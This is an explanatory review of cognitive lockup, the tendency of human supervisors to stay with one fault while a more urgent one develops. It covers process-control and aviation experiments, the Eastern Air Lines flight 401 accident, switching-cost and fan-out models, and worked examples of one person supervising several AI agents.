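# Cognitive lockup and the supervision of several automated systems or AI agents at once

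## What cognitive lockup is and the 1989 experiment that found it

Cognitive lockup is the tendency of a person who supervises several systems to stay with one fault and delay acting on others, even when one of the others is more urgent. Suppose an operator looks after four heated water tanks. The heater on the first tank fails, and the operator starts working out why. A minute later, the third tank's outlet sticks shut and the water in it begins to rise. The operator may notice the rising water and still finish with the heater first. Even if the operator handles both faults competently, the third tank may have overflowed by then.

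The standard definition comes from research on process control, the running of industrial plants. Moray and Rotenberg (1989), in *Fault management in process control*, defined cognitive lockup as the tendency of operators to deal with disturbances sequentially. Schreuder and Mioch, in *The effect of time pressure and task completion on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, strengthened the definition by adding that operators are reluctant to switch to another task even if it has a higher priority. SKYbrary's *Cognitive Lockup* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, gives pilots both parts of the definition. The two parts need different evidence, because it is often sensible to handle faults one at a time, but not to stay with a minor fault while a serious one gets worse.

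The term also has another sense in the older literature. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) use cognitive lockup as another name for fixation, in which a person forms a reasonable view of a situation early on and then fails to revise it as contrary evidence comes in. Fixation can occur with a single problem, whereas lockup in Moray and Rotenberg's sense requires at least two.

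### Supervisory control and faults that overlap

Lockup is a problem of supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Power plants and modern aircraft are typical cases, and a person who oversees several AI agents is in a similar position. The psychologist Neville Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, had already divided the work into two phases. The first, normal running, is essentially a search. The supervisor knows the target value of each variable and how far it may stray, and scans the displays for any that has strayed further. In the second phase, when a variable has strayed too far, the supervisor must become an active controller again and may have to open valves, throw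 switches or fly the aircraft by hand.

The second phase interferes with the first. A supervisor diagnosing a fault must still watch the rest of the plant, but can look in only one direction at a time.

Whether finishing one repair before starting the next does any harm depends on timing. Suppose one fault takes five minutes to repair and another takes two. If the second arrives after the operator has repaired the first, working in sequence does no harm. But suppose the second arrives one minute into the first repair and will cause damage unless the operator clears it within three minutes, by minute four. An operator who finishes the first repair gets to the second fault at minute five, which is too late. An operator who switches at once clears the second fault by minute three and finishes the first at minute seven, plus the time needed to resume the interrupted repair. The total work is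 nearly the same in both cases. If the second fault could have waited ten minutes, finishing the first repair would have been the better choice.

So serial fault management (finishing one fault before starting the next) can do damage only when faults overlap, and even then it may not. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, by Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, explains the design of the 1989 experiment this way. Lockup does not occur when people can perform all their tasks consecutively, so Moray and Rotenberg built a task that prevented this.

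### From a hypothesis about looking to a finding about acting

In a 1980 review, nine years before the experiment, Moray wrote that supervisors who have become consciously concerned with an abnormal situation show "a pronounced tendency to 'lock up'" and to take in information from only a small part of the display. He reasoned that because the variables in a plant are correlated, an operator who finds one abnormal reading will expect to find others among the variables causally tied to it, and will look there. This narrows the search and speeds up the diagnosis if only one thing is wrong, but the operator may miss an unrelated failure elsewhere in the plant. Moray therefore suggested that automatic systems should track where the operator was sampling information, to catch an operator stuck in a bad pattern.

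In 1980, lockup was a tentative hypothesis, mainly about where people look. Moray warned that there was very little direct research on supervisory control and that he had extrapolated most of his review from more conventional laboratory studies.

A record of control actions alone could not have tested the hypothesis. When an operator leaves a failing subsystem alone, such a record doesn't show whether the operator never looked at it, looked but missed the fault, or saw the fault and put off dealing with it. Moray and Rotenberg therefore also recorded eye movements, which they thought gave considerable insight beyond the traditional measures of operator performance.

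Their operators supervised a simulated thermal hydraulic system, a plant that heats water and moves it around. It had four subsystems. Moray and Rotenberg based it on the psychologist Edward Crossman's waterbath task, a small laboratory version of process control in which the water responds slowly to the operator's actions. The operator had to keep temperature, level and flow at their set points, or target values, and correct any fault that pushed them away. A slow process is good for studying divided supervision because operators must wait for each correction to take effect and can check the other subsystems in the meantime.

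In one scenario, a single fault occurred in one subsystem, and the operator could concentrate on it. In another, a second fault occurred in a different subsystem before the operator could have dealt with the first. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants took much longer to shift their attention to the second fault than to the first.

The delay alone is a modest result. Operators were only monitoring when the first fault arrived, but they were partway through a repair when the second arrived, and anyone would be slower in that position. The eye movements make the delay more interesting. Operators looked at a faulty subsystem more often than a healthy one, but their individual fixations (the pauses of the gaze on one spot) did not get longer, so the extra looking time came entirely from more fixations. During lockup, an operator might look at the other subsystems but still be slow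 to act on them.

This last observation distinguishes cognitive lockup from attentional tunnelling, in which a person looks at one source of information for too long and neglects others. Tunnelling would produce the same late response, and the two may well occur together. But lockup can happen without tunnelling, since an operator can look at the second subsystem well before doing anything about it. The word "attention" in Mioch and colleagues' summary does not distinguish the two. The difference matters in practice because a louder alarm may help an operator who has not looked at the second subsystem, but it does much less for one who has already looked and carried on with the first.

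A fixation shows only where the eyes were pointing. An operator can look straight at a gauge without registering that its reading is wrong, especially while still working out a diagnosis of something else. The eye movements are therefore evidence against the claim that operators never looked, but they do not establish that operators recognized the second fault and chose to leave it. To show that, an experiment would need to have operators mark each fault as they detected it.

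According to Mioch and colleagues, Moray and Rotenberg attributed the operators' delay to limited capacity for processing information. Schreuder and Mioch write that the 1989 study gave no explanation, even though Tina Mioch is an author of both papers. The disagreement is probably about what counts as an explanation. Comparing scenarios with one fault and with two can reveal a delay, but it does not vary an operator's mental capacity independently of the number of faults, so limited capacity is an interpretation of the result that the experiment did not test.

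The capacity interpretation at least has a precedent in Moray's work. He had concluded from the attention research of the 1960s and 1970s that the brain has several subsystems, some of which can work in parallel, but that conscious behaviour is "strictly single channel". On his account, routine monitoring can run almost automatically alongside other tasks, but diagnosis cannot. Conscious control also takes priority over automatic control, so an operator who starts to reason about a fault stops sampling the plant in the practised way. This capacity limit has little to do with being overworked. Moray had in mind reports of operators who made serious mistakes with no obvious overload and often without much time pressure. The main rival explanation is that operators could switch tasks, but a bias leads them to decide to stay with the current one.

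### Eastern Air Lines flight 401

Writers on lockup nearly always illustrate it with the same accident. Mioch and colleagues call the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 the most famous example of it, and SKYbrary uses it as well. Usually the story takes a few lines: a pilot worried about the landing gear, missed or ignored warnings that the aircraft was losing height, and crashed. The investigators' account, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), is a good deal more complicated. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.)

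On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board was approaching Miami from New York. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose gear is down and locked did not come on. At 23:34 they broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet. Two minutes later the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer removed the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer down into an electronics bay below the cockpit to check the gear by eye, and a maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit later went down to help.

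At 23:37:24, while the captain was giving the second officer this order, the aircraft dipped slightly and lost 100 feet. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed on the control wheel as he turned to speak, switching off the autopilot's altitude hold without noticing. About 30 seconds passed before the crew noticed this first loss and someone corrected it. Then, 160 seconds before impact, a series of engine power reductions began which, together with slight nose-down movements of the controls, put the aircraft into a descent.

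The captain and first officer talked for more than two minutes about the lens assembly and how it might have been put in wrong. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime sounded in the cockpit to signal that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude. No one mentioned it or corrected the altitude. An approach controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were "comin' along out there". The crew said they would like to turn back to the airport, and began the turn. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." He then asked whether they were still at two thousand. The aircraft struck the Everglades seven seconds after his first remark. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors died later of their injuries.

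The crew almost certainly did not knowingly put off the second problem. The NTSB found that they did not hear the chime and did not monitor the flight instruments until seconds before impact. Silence on a voice recorder is weak evidence by itself, since people can hear a sound and dismiss it. But one of the pilots asked whether the aircraft was still at its assigned height, which he would not have done if he had known about the descent and postponed dealing with it.

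Schreuder and Mioch's statement that multiple warnings "were ignored", including a remark by the air traffic controller, is therefore misleading. The controller's remark was a question that did not mention altitude. He knew that his equipment could show a false reading for up to three scans, and the crew's prompt reply reassured him. An amber light should have come on with the chime and kept flashing, but as Eastern had configured the aircraft, it did not operate below 2,500 feet. The last warning, from the radio altimeter, came two seconds before impact. Mioch and colleagues' statement that the pilot "missed" the signals is more accurate, although they too count air traffic control as one of those signals.

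The outcome of Flight 401 thus fits the definition of lockup, since the crew stayed with a small fault while a fatal one went uncorrected. Their behaviour was closer to attentional tunnelling, and only partly that, because they still spoke to the controller and turned the aircraft when asked. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots deliberately eased back the throttles, probably because they had noticed that the airspeed was too high and had looked at no other instrument. They were attending to parts of the flying and leaving altitude to an autopilot that was no longer holding it. Their error looks at least as much like misplaced trust in automation as like an inability to turn away from the landing gear problem, and the NTSB wrote of overreliance on automatic equipment.

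We also judge the crew with hindsight, knowing which half-second of sound mattered when they did not. Woods and colleagues warn that it is hard to set a standard for which cue should have alerted people, and very easy to set it by the outcome. This one accident shows that a qualified crew, led by a captain with 29,700 flying hours, can fly an otherwise sound aircraft into the ground on a clear night while preoccupied with an indicator whose two bulbs had burned out. It does not show how often crews become this absorbed, because accident reports do not cover the crews who look up in time.

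The accident also cannot be traced to a single cause. The NTSB described it as the cumulative result of several minor deviations from normal procedure. Its list of distractions includes the captain's failure to clearly assign anyone to fly the aircraft after the autopilot was on, which has little to do with any one person's mental limits. Three crew members and a maintenance specialist were available, and in the final minutes all four were working on the nose gear.

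## Later experiments on why operators stay with the first fault

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues, 1996), participants supervised four independent subsystems of a ship. When a reading drifted, they had to request more information about the subsystem, diagnose the cause and choose a correction. If another subsystem failed in the meantime, they could stabilise it to stop it from getting worse and gain time for the diagnosis. Most participants did not do this and instead dealt with the disturbances one after another.

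This seems to count against the idea that lockup comes from limited mental capacity, because stabilising a subsystem is presumably easier than diagnosing it, and an overstretched supervisor has the most reason to do it. But the participants also neglected their monitoring while they were diagnosing, so some may not have known that anything needed stabilising. The habit was common but not universal, and participants differed a great deal in strategy and in how well they reasoned.

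Two of the same researchers found it again in people whose training was closer to the job. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) had 39 students from maritime courses diagnose disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms lengthened the time students took to solve problems and changed how often they checked the subsystems. The students also tended to handle disturbances one at a time, which was one reason they did poorly when faults spread. Kerstholt and Passenier called this tunnel vision, but they describe serial fault management.

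In their other experiment, 30 students used a support tool. One version required them to enter the values of the symptoms before it gave advice, while an automatic version supplied the correct action straight away. The advice was the same, but students with the automatic version took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the tools, the two groups performed equally well, although those who had entered the symptoms themselves approached problems in a more structured way. These results don't show that either tool made students quicker to leave one fault for another, but they are a reason for caution about trying to reduce lockup by having a machine supply the answer to shorten the current repair.

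In the largest of the repetitions, *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016), 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions. When one automation failure followed another, participants reacted more slowly to the later one. They had also taken standardised tests of working memory (the ability to hold and use information over a short period) and sustained attention. People who scored well reacted somewhat faster to an initial failure, and their advantage grew when another failure followed.

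A capacity limit would produce that pattern, but the pattern does not rule out a biased decision, because Jipp counted flexibility in executive functioning as part of working memory, and a person who is good at changing course may decide better when to do so. She also used the weaker definition of lockup, a delay in responding to consecutive failures. To test whether people stay with a fault they know to be less urgent, an experimenter has to make sure that they have noticed the other fault and can tell that it matters more.

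### Meij's ship fires

*Sticking to plans: capacity limitation or decision-making bias?* (Meij, 2004) came much closer to this. It is a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, and Kerstholt was one of its supervisors. Participants watched a simulated ship for fires. When they saw one, they clicked on it, then diagnosed its priority and the treatment it needed. Two fires could burn at once, and participants had to decide which to fight.

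The click provided proof of detection, which the 1989 experiment had lacked. According to Mioch and colleagues, Meij's participants detected the second fire but did not tend to it until they had dealt with the first. So at least in this task, lockup was not a failure to notice the second fire.

Meij then tested the capacity explanation directly. He made it harder to diagnose priority and treatment, and varied whether the second fire broke out during or after the diagnosis of the first. If diagnosis draws on a limited supply of mental effort, a harder diagnosis should leave less for everything else. But Mioch and colleagues report that the added difficulty neither delayed detection of the second fire nor increased lockup.

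Limited capacity could still explain Meij's result if, as Moray held, conscious thought is a single channel, because an easy diagnosis would fill that channel as completely as a hard one. The result would then count only against the idea of capacity as a supply that runs down gradually. But the participants had already interrupted themselves to click on the new fire before going back, so whatever occupied the channel did not prevent them from breaking off long enough to mark an emergency.

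Meij's participants also responded to incentives. As Schreuder and Mioch describe his thesis, lockup fell considerably when the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks. A better reward would not have enabled people to switch if they had been unable to. Yet some lockup remained, and the time and effort of switching tasks had to be disproportionately low before participants would abandon what they were doing. Meij interpreted this as a bias in their decision-making. It is the best evidence of bias in his experiments, because participants had good reason to switch and still needed more incentive than they should have.

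Two later accounts of his findings on how far along the task was conflict. Schreuder and Mioch write that participants who had already invested a lot in a task stuck with it when it was nearly complete, but tended to abandon it when much remained to be done. Mioch and colleagues write that lockup became more likely with prior investment and with the time needed to complete the task, which seems to mean that people were more likely to stay when more work remained. Schreuder and Mioch's account is more detailed and probably correct. If so, the results do not fit an ordinary sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already invested, because heavy investment would have kept participants on the task however much remained.

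Meij suggested that time pressure explained the pattern. He thought that someone who has spent a long time on a fire has relatively little time left, so they hurry to finish if the end is close and give up if it is not. However, he had not varied time pressure separately.

### Three questions out of four

Schreuder and Mioch did so in 2011, using the same fire-fighting task with 46 participants, mostly students and staff or trainees of TNO, the Dutch research institute where the experiment originated. To put out a fire, a participant asked up to four yes-or-no questions (are there injuries? is it an oil fire?) and followed a printed decision tree to the right action. Each question froze the controls for four seconds if the fire was normal and for one second if it was urgent. Urgent fires had a different symbol.

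In the test scenarios, a normal fire came first and an urgent fire broke out after the participant had answered either one question or three, which was 25% or 75% of the task. Schreuder and Mioch varied time pressure by changing the deadline for the normal fire, shown on a timer. Participants had 55 seconds under low pressure, at least twice what they needed, and 20 or 25 seconds under high pressure, which was barely enough. Each participant met all four combinations twice, mixed in with 17 other scenarios included to disguise the pattern.

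How close participants were to finishing made a large difference. They put out the normal fire before turning to the urgent one in 43% of scenarios when they were 75% of the way through, and in 11% when they were 25% through. They took 5.9 seconds to switch in the nearly finished scenarios and 4.1 seconds in the others, although they had taken only 1.1 seconds to respond to the normal fire when it appeared. The switching times are not really independent evidence, because participants who finished the normal fire first would reach the urgent one later. Even with one question left, participants switched more often than not.

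Time pressure had no detectable effect on either measure, and it did not strengthen the effect of completion. Practice reduced lockup from 34% of scenarios at the first attempt to 21% at the second, though people remained more likely to stay with a fire they had nearly finished dealing with.

Under the scoring rules, the participants who stayed with the normal fire were making a mistake. Participants gained three points for saving an urgent fire and lost three for failing to save it, while a normal fire was worth one point either way. Schreuder and Mioch had also timed the urgent fire so that anyone who finished the normal fire first would be too late to save it.

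| What the participant does | Normal fire | Urgent fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the normal fire first | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Switches, with time to return to the normal fire | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Switches, and loses the normal fire | −1 | +3 | +2 |

But the participants did not know that finishing first would always lose the urgent fire, because the screen showed no deadline for it and nobody told them. If a participant put the chance of still saving the urgent fire after the normal one was out at *p*, finishing first was worth 1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2 points on average. If switching meant losing the normal fire, a successful switch was worth 2 points, so finishing first was the better bet whenever *p* was above two thirds. The prize made this bet more attractive, because only the participant with the highest score won the 20 euros and a safe but lower score won nothing.

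Schreuder and Mioch saw part of this problem. They pointed out that participants had an incentive to gamble when the normal fire was nearly out and its deadline was close, but stayed no more often in that condition than when they had plenty of time to save both fires. This answer is fair as far as it goes, because with plenty of time, switching is worth 4 points and finishing the normal fire first can never earn more.

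Finishing the current fire first can be as good as switching, though, if *p*, the chance that the urgent fire will wait, is close to 1. A participant who is sure it will wait expects to lose nothing by finishing, and avoids having to resume an interrupted diagnosis later. Such confidence is more reasonable near the end of a task. In pilot runs, each additional question added about four seconds to the time needed for a normal fire, so a participant with one question left could expect to be free very soon, while one with two or three left would need roughly eight to twelve seconds more, plus the time to choose an action. Some of the gap between 43% and 11% may therefore reflect a guess about how long the urgent fire could wait, rather than a tendency to stay with a task because it is nearly finished.

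The improvement with practice may mean that participants who saw an urgent fire burn down learned to resist finishing their current task, or just that they learned urgent fires burn down quickly. A better test would display both deadlines and compare a task with one long step left to a task with three short steps left that takes the same time to finish. If people still stayed with the one-step task, it would be hard to explain their choice as a sensible estimate of time.

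The ship-fire results are good evidence that operators often decide to stay with the first fault, but weaker evidence that the decision is irrational. Schreuder and Mioch conclude that the cause is a decision-making bias, triggered by the perception that a task is almost complete. But a choice shows bias only if it is a bad one given what the person knows, and their participants didn't know the one fact that made finishing the current task first the wrong choice.

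### Does time pressure matter?

In the same year as the ship-fire experiment, Mioch co-wrote a study whose results suggested the opposite. Looije and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, put 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator, varied time pressure, the number of tasks and task completion, and measured how long the pilots took to start a new, high-priority task. The results suggested that time pressure and a high number of tasks, along with the effort these required of the pilots, made lockup more likely.

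Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues (2011), in *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person*, reached a similar conclusion using a generic cockpit simulator. Pilots flew two approaches, and in both the second autopilot failed and then the runway changed. In one approach these events came later, which left less time for the briefing. Pilots were more prone to lockup on that approach and flew less accurately. How much the time pressure affected their flying depended on the pilot.

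Neither simulator result overturns the null result with the fires. Jipp and colleagues measured how far the aircraft strayed from its route, but a rushed pilot may stray without having stuck to the wrong task. A late start on a new task is better evidence, but having more to do can also cause it. The null result has limits too. Schreuder and Mioch chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one, and they limited their conclusion to fixed deadlines. They also put time pressure only on the normal fire, whereas in a cockpit it affects every task at once. A short deadline gives a person a reason to finish the task quickly but also a reason to abandon it, and the two effects could cancel out.

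Heavy load can even cause the opposite error, in which a supervisor switches tasks too often and needs help staying with one. Schreuder and Mioch cite a 2006 study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman in which people handled emergencies on a ship. When time pressure, the number of tasks and the difficulty of the thinking were all high, participants did not know what to do. They showed no lockup and switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required.

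Reviews can make the effect of time pressure on lockup seem more settled than it is. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, first describes the ship-fire experiment as showing a significant increase in lockup under time constraints, and later, correctly, as finding no such increase from time pressure alone. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that a short deadline on the current task does not by itself reliably keep people on that task. It is still uncertain whether general haste does so in trained pilots, and the studies that suggest it does are small or indirect.

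### Whether supervisors stop monitoring

The experimental results also seem to conflict on whether people keep watching the rest of the system. Kerstholt and colleagues found that participants neglected monitoring while they diagnosed a fault. But Meij's participants still detected the second fire, and Moray and Rotenberg's operators had looked at other subsystems during lockup.

The most likely reason is that a fire in the later task was easier to notice than a drifting reading in the 1996 task. The 1996 supervisor had to check whether the subsystems had drifted from where they should be, and someone who stopped checking would miss a slow drift. A fire appeared as a new symbol on a picture of a ship, which people could notice without searching for it. Diagnosing one fault may well keep people from checking for others without preventing them from noticing an obvious signal. This fits Moray's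 view that diagnosis displaces routine monitoring.

It also means that limited capacity and a decision to stay may both contribute to lockup. Capacity may determine whether a supervisor finds the other fault, and a decision may determine whether the supervisor then switches to it. A plant operator could fail at either point. Participants in the ship-fire task could hardly fail at the first, so the task is useful for studying the decision but a poor basis for estimating how often supervisors miss faults.

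### From students to trained operators

Schreuder and Mioch argue that their results apply to people in general. They reason that people solve well-defined problems, such as puzzles, with general-purpose heuristics (mental shortcuts) that do not depend on special abilities. Because fighting the simulated fires was a well-defined problem and lockup occurred during it, they conclude that lockup is such a heuristic.

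This argument assumes most of its conclusion. A person who has spent years learning which alarms can wait may not have the tendency seen in a puzzle-like task, or may not have it to the same degree. Even with 15 minutes of training and about 15 minutes of testing, participants' rate of lockup fell by more than a third between one attempt and the next. There is little reason to expect the figures of 43% and 11% to hold for a ship's engineer or an airline captain.

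At least the direction of the effect might carry over to trained operators. If people are more willing to finish a task when they are close to the end, experience could reduce that willingness without removing it, and real work does not always display a deadline for the more urgent problem either. But a trained operator often knows much better than a student how long a fault can wait. If the students were mainly guessing about time, that knowledge could remove much of the effect, whereas a real attachment to finishing would be harder to train away.

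The maritime students in the 2000 study are closer to working operators, and the pilots in the simulator studies are closer still. But Looije and Mioch list as a limitation of their research that lockup can rarely be observed, and 16 pilots provide very few cases to count.

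## Models of when to switch and how many systems one person can supervise

Reluctance to switch should produce much the same behavior whether it comes from limited capacity or from a biased decision. A supervisor would leave the current task only for a much more important one. In 2010 Mioch and colleagues built this idea into a simulated pilot, a program intended to help designers create cockpit displays that make lockup less likely.

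The simulated pilot has several active goals at any moment, such as watching a storm and dealing with a failed engine. An expert gives each goal a starting priority, which then rises for as long as the goal waits. The simulated pilot drops its current goal only when another goal's priority exceeds the current one's plus a switching cost:

switching cost = base cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

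Time pressure is the time the current task requires divided by the time available for it, so a 25-second task with 100 seconds available has a time pressure of 0.25. Values below 0.75 count as zero.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The base cost is 2, and the pilot has just started on a minor fault with a priority of 5 that will take 40 seconds to fix. A second fault appears with a priority of 6, which rises by 1 every ten seconds. If there is no time pressure, the switching cost is 2 × 2 = 4, so the pilot switches when the second fault's priority passes 9, after 30 seconds. Now suppose the pilot has only 50 seconds to fix the minor fault. Time pressure is 40/50, or 0.8, and the switching cost rises to 2 × 2.8 = 5.6. The second fault's priority would have to pass 10.6, which takes 46 seconds, and by then the pilot has already finished the first repair. (The example keeps time pressure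 constant, whereas the program recalculates it every 50 milliseconds.)

The number of goals matters more in this formula than the deadline. Each extra goal adds 1 to the sum in brackets, while time pressure adds at most 1 as long as the pilot has enough time to finish the task. A pilot with three goals and no deadline is therefore at least as reluctant to switch as one with two goals and a tight deadline.

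### Where the formula came from

Both terms come from a theory of cognitive task load, the demands a job makes on an operator's thinking. Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, rated jobs in ship control rooms on three scales: how much of the time the operator is occupied, how much of the work requires reasoning rather than habit or a known procedure, and how often the operator must switch between sets of tasks. He expected lockup when time occupied and switching were both high, regardless of the amount of reasoning, and overload when all three were high.

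Mioch and colleagues left reasoning out of their formula because Meij's harder diagnoses had not increased lockup. They also replaced the number of switches with the number of goals the pilot could switch to. The number of goals makes more sense as a cause of lockup, because an operator who is constantly switching is not stuck on one task.

Schreuder and Mioch describe two explanations for the switching cost. One school of psychologists attributes it to a mental bottleneck that one task must clear before another can enter. Another attributes it to a flexible control process that takes time to set up for a new task. The formula makes the simulated pilot behave the same way under either explanation. A high switching cost is not necessarily a mistake, because if leaving a repair really wastes a lot of time, a sensible pilot should wait for a better reason to leave it.

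### How the model compares with the experiments

In the ship-fire experiment, participants stayed with the first fire no more often in the hurried scenarios than in the others, although the formula implies that they would. Time pressure was at least 0.88 in the hurried scenarios and at most 0.40 in the others, on either side of the 0.75 threshold. With two fires burning, the formula makes the switching cost at least 44% higher in the hurried scenarios (2.88 times its base value instead of 2).

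A higher cost would not have changed the behaviour of people who were either far from switching or certain to switch. But participants with one question left stayed in 43% of scenarios, so many of them were presumably close to indifferent between staying and switching. The formula omits how nearly finished the first fire was, which had the only strong effect in that experiment.

The results for the pilots in *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* provide better support, although they may be due mostly to the number of tasks, as the formula would predict.

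Overload is a more serious problem for the model. *Cognitive task load in a naval ship control centre* (Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman, 2006) tested Neerincx's theory on people handling ship emergencies. Lecture slides in TNO's *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009) describe what is probably the same research. In a realistic simulator of a frigate's control centre, people worked through eight scenarios that combined high and low values on the three scales. In further trials aboard three frigates, people were occupied 79% of the time and changed task sets about 2.1 times a minute in the extreme scenario, compared with 48% and 1.6 times a minute in the scenario designed to be optimal.

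Grootjen and colleagues found that overloaded people switched too often, whereas the formula gives its highest switching costs under overload. A simulated pilot can still switch often if its waiting goals gain priority quickly enough, but overload can never increase its tendency to switch.

Neerincx's original theory accounts for this a little better, because it has a separate category for overload. Perhaps people who are busy with problems they understand tend to stay with one, while those who don't understand their problems keep switching between them. This is a guess, but if it is right, an alert that prompts a supervisor to switch might help the first group and make things worse for the second.

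The model is also hard to test on the length of a delay, because a large enough base cost can reproduce almost any delay. Mioch and colleagues took most of their parameter values from the literature and were still evaluating them when they published. Singh describes a run of the model in which a simulated pilot is watching a thunderstorm when an engine fails. The pilot recognises the failure but keeps watching the storm, and turns to the engine only after the priority of the engine failure has risen far enough. Singh lists this among experimental findings on lockup, but no real pilot took part, and the delay follows from the switching cost that the programmers put in.

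### Fan-out

The switching-threshold model concerns what one person does next. Researchers who study teams of robots have asked how many machines that person can look after in the first place. Their usual measure is fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define using two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before it can run alone again. (Olsen and Goodrich use "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the person's head and is hard to time.)

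A robot that runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention takes up 3 minutes in every 15, or a fifth of the person's time. One person can therefore look after five of them:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the second version. A person can attend to four other robots during the 12 minutes that the first can run alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot itself.

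Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for identical robots that do not depend on one another. For a mixed team, they check whether the person can leave each robot alone long enough to deal with all the others. A single robot that needs frequent attention can make a team unmanageable. If one robot needs attention after two minutes and each of the others takes three minutes to deal with, the person can't deal with even one of the others without getting back to the first robot late.

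In practice the bound tends to be too high. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This method consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and often did not trust them to get round small obstacles. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a robot can run by itself from how long its supervisor thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can handle.

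Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and recalling takes longer when the robots' situations are more varied. Interaction time measured with one robot will therefore be an underestimate for someone supervising ten.

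Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that fan-out assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from robot to robot in sequence, as the robots' performance requires. Even when the times used to calculate fan-out are accurate, a supervisor in lockup breaks this assumption by staying with one system when the next is due.

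### When staying with a fault does harm

This example shows what such a supervisor would lose through lockup. Five AI agents each run alone for 12 minutes and then need 3 minutes of attention, so fan-out is five and the supervisor has no spare time. The agents need attention three minutes apart. When the supervisor reaches the first one, it has a fault that will take 15 minutes to fix.

Suppose the supervisor stays until the fault is fixed. The second agent comes due at minute 3 and waits until minute 15, and the third comes due at minute 6 and waits until minute 18. Each of the other four agents waits 12 minutes in this way, so the total loss is 15 + 48 = 63 agent-minutes.

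If the supervisor instead serves the other four agents on schedule and gives the faulty one only its usual 3 minutes in every 15, the repair takes five turns and ends at minute 63. The faulty agent is out of action for all of that time and the others lose nothing, so the total loss is again 63 minutes.

The two options tie because each adds 48 agent-minutes to the 15-minute repair. The repair takes 12 minutes longer than an ordinary turn. Either those 12 minutes hold up four agents, or the faulty agent waits through four 12-minute rounds of work on the others.

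Time lost in switching breaks the tie in favour of staying. If the supervisor needs a minute to resume the repair each time, every turn after the first adds only two minutes of progress. The repair then takes seven turns and ends at minute 93.

When the supervisor has spare time, switching between agents loses less time than staying with the fault. With three agents instead of five, the supervisor has 6 free minutes in every 15. A supervisor who stays with the fault makes the other two agents wait 12 minutes each, for a total loss of 39 minutes. A supervisor who serves those two on schedule can work on the repair in the free minutes and finish it at minute 27, with no loss to the others.

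| Illustration | Loss if the supervisor stays with the fault | Loss if the supervisor serves the others on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, no switching cost | 63 agent-minutes | 63 agent-minutes |
| Five agents, one minute to resume the repair | 63 agent-minutes | 93 agent-minutes |
| Three agents, no switching cost | 39 agent-minutes | 27 agent-minutes |

So lockup does no extra harm when the supervisor is fully occupied, switching carries no penalty and all waiting is equally harmless. When switching does carry a penalty, lockup is the better policy for a fully occupied supervisor.

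In all of these totals, a waiting agent counts as idle. Suppose instead that the second of the five agents has misunderstood its instructions and, from minute 3, is overwriting files that the others need. A supervisor who stays with the first fault lets this go on for 12 minutes. One who deals with the second agent at minute 3 and then returns to the repair prevents the damage. With no switching cost, the lost time still comes to 63 agent-minutes: 18 for the faulty agent, 12 for each of the three that wait, and 9 for the second agent when it next comes due. The supervisor therefore needs to interrupt the repair only for the agent that can't wait, and doesn't have to keep to the schedule for the rest.

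### Simulator tests with several automated tasks

In both models, the supervisor knows which system needs attention. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants had to find this out for themselves while monitoring three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable one, but eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three.

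They also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives the supervisor something to check, much like the fire symbol in the ship experiments, while a miss, like a drifting reading, does not. Detection was worse under high workload but varied little with a display's reliability. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust or distrust the system as a whole. If so, someone supervising systems of differing reliability may not give the least reliable ones the extra attention they need. But the experiment measured whether people noticed a failure, not whether they would leave one fault to deal with another.

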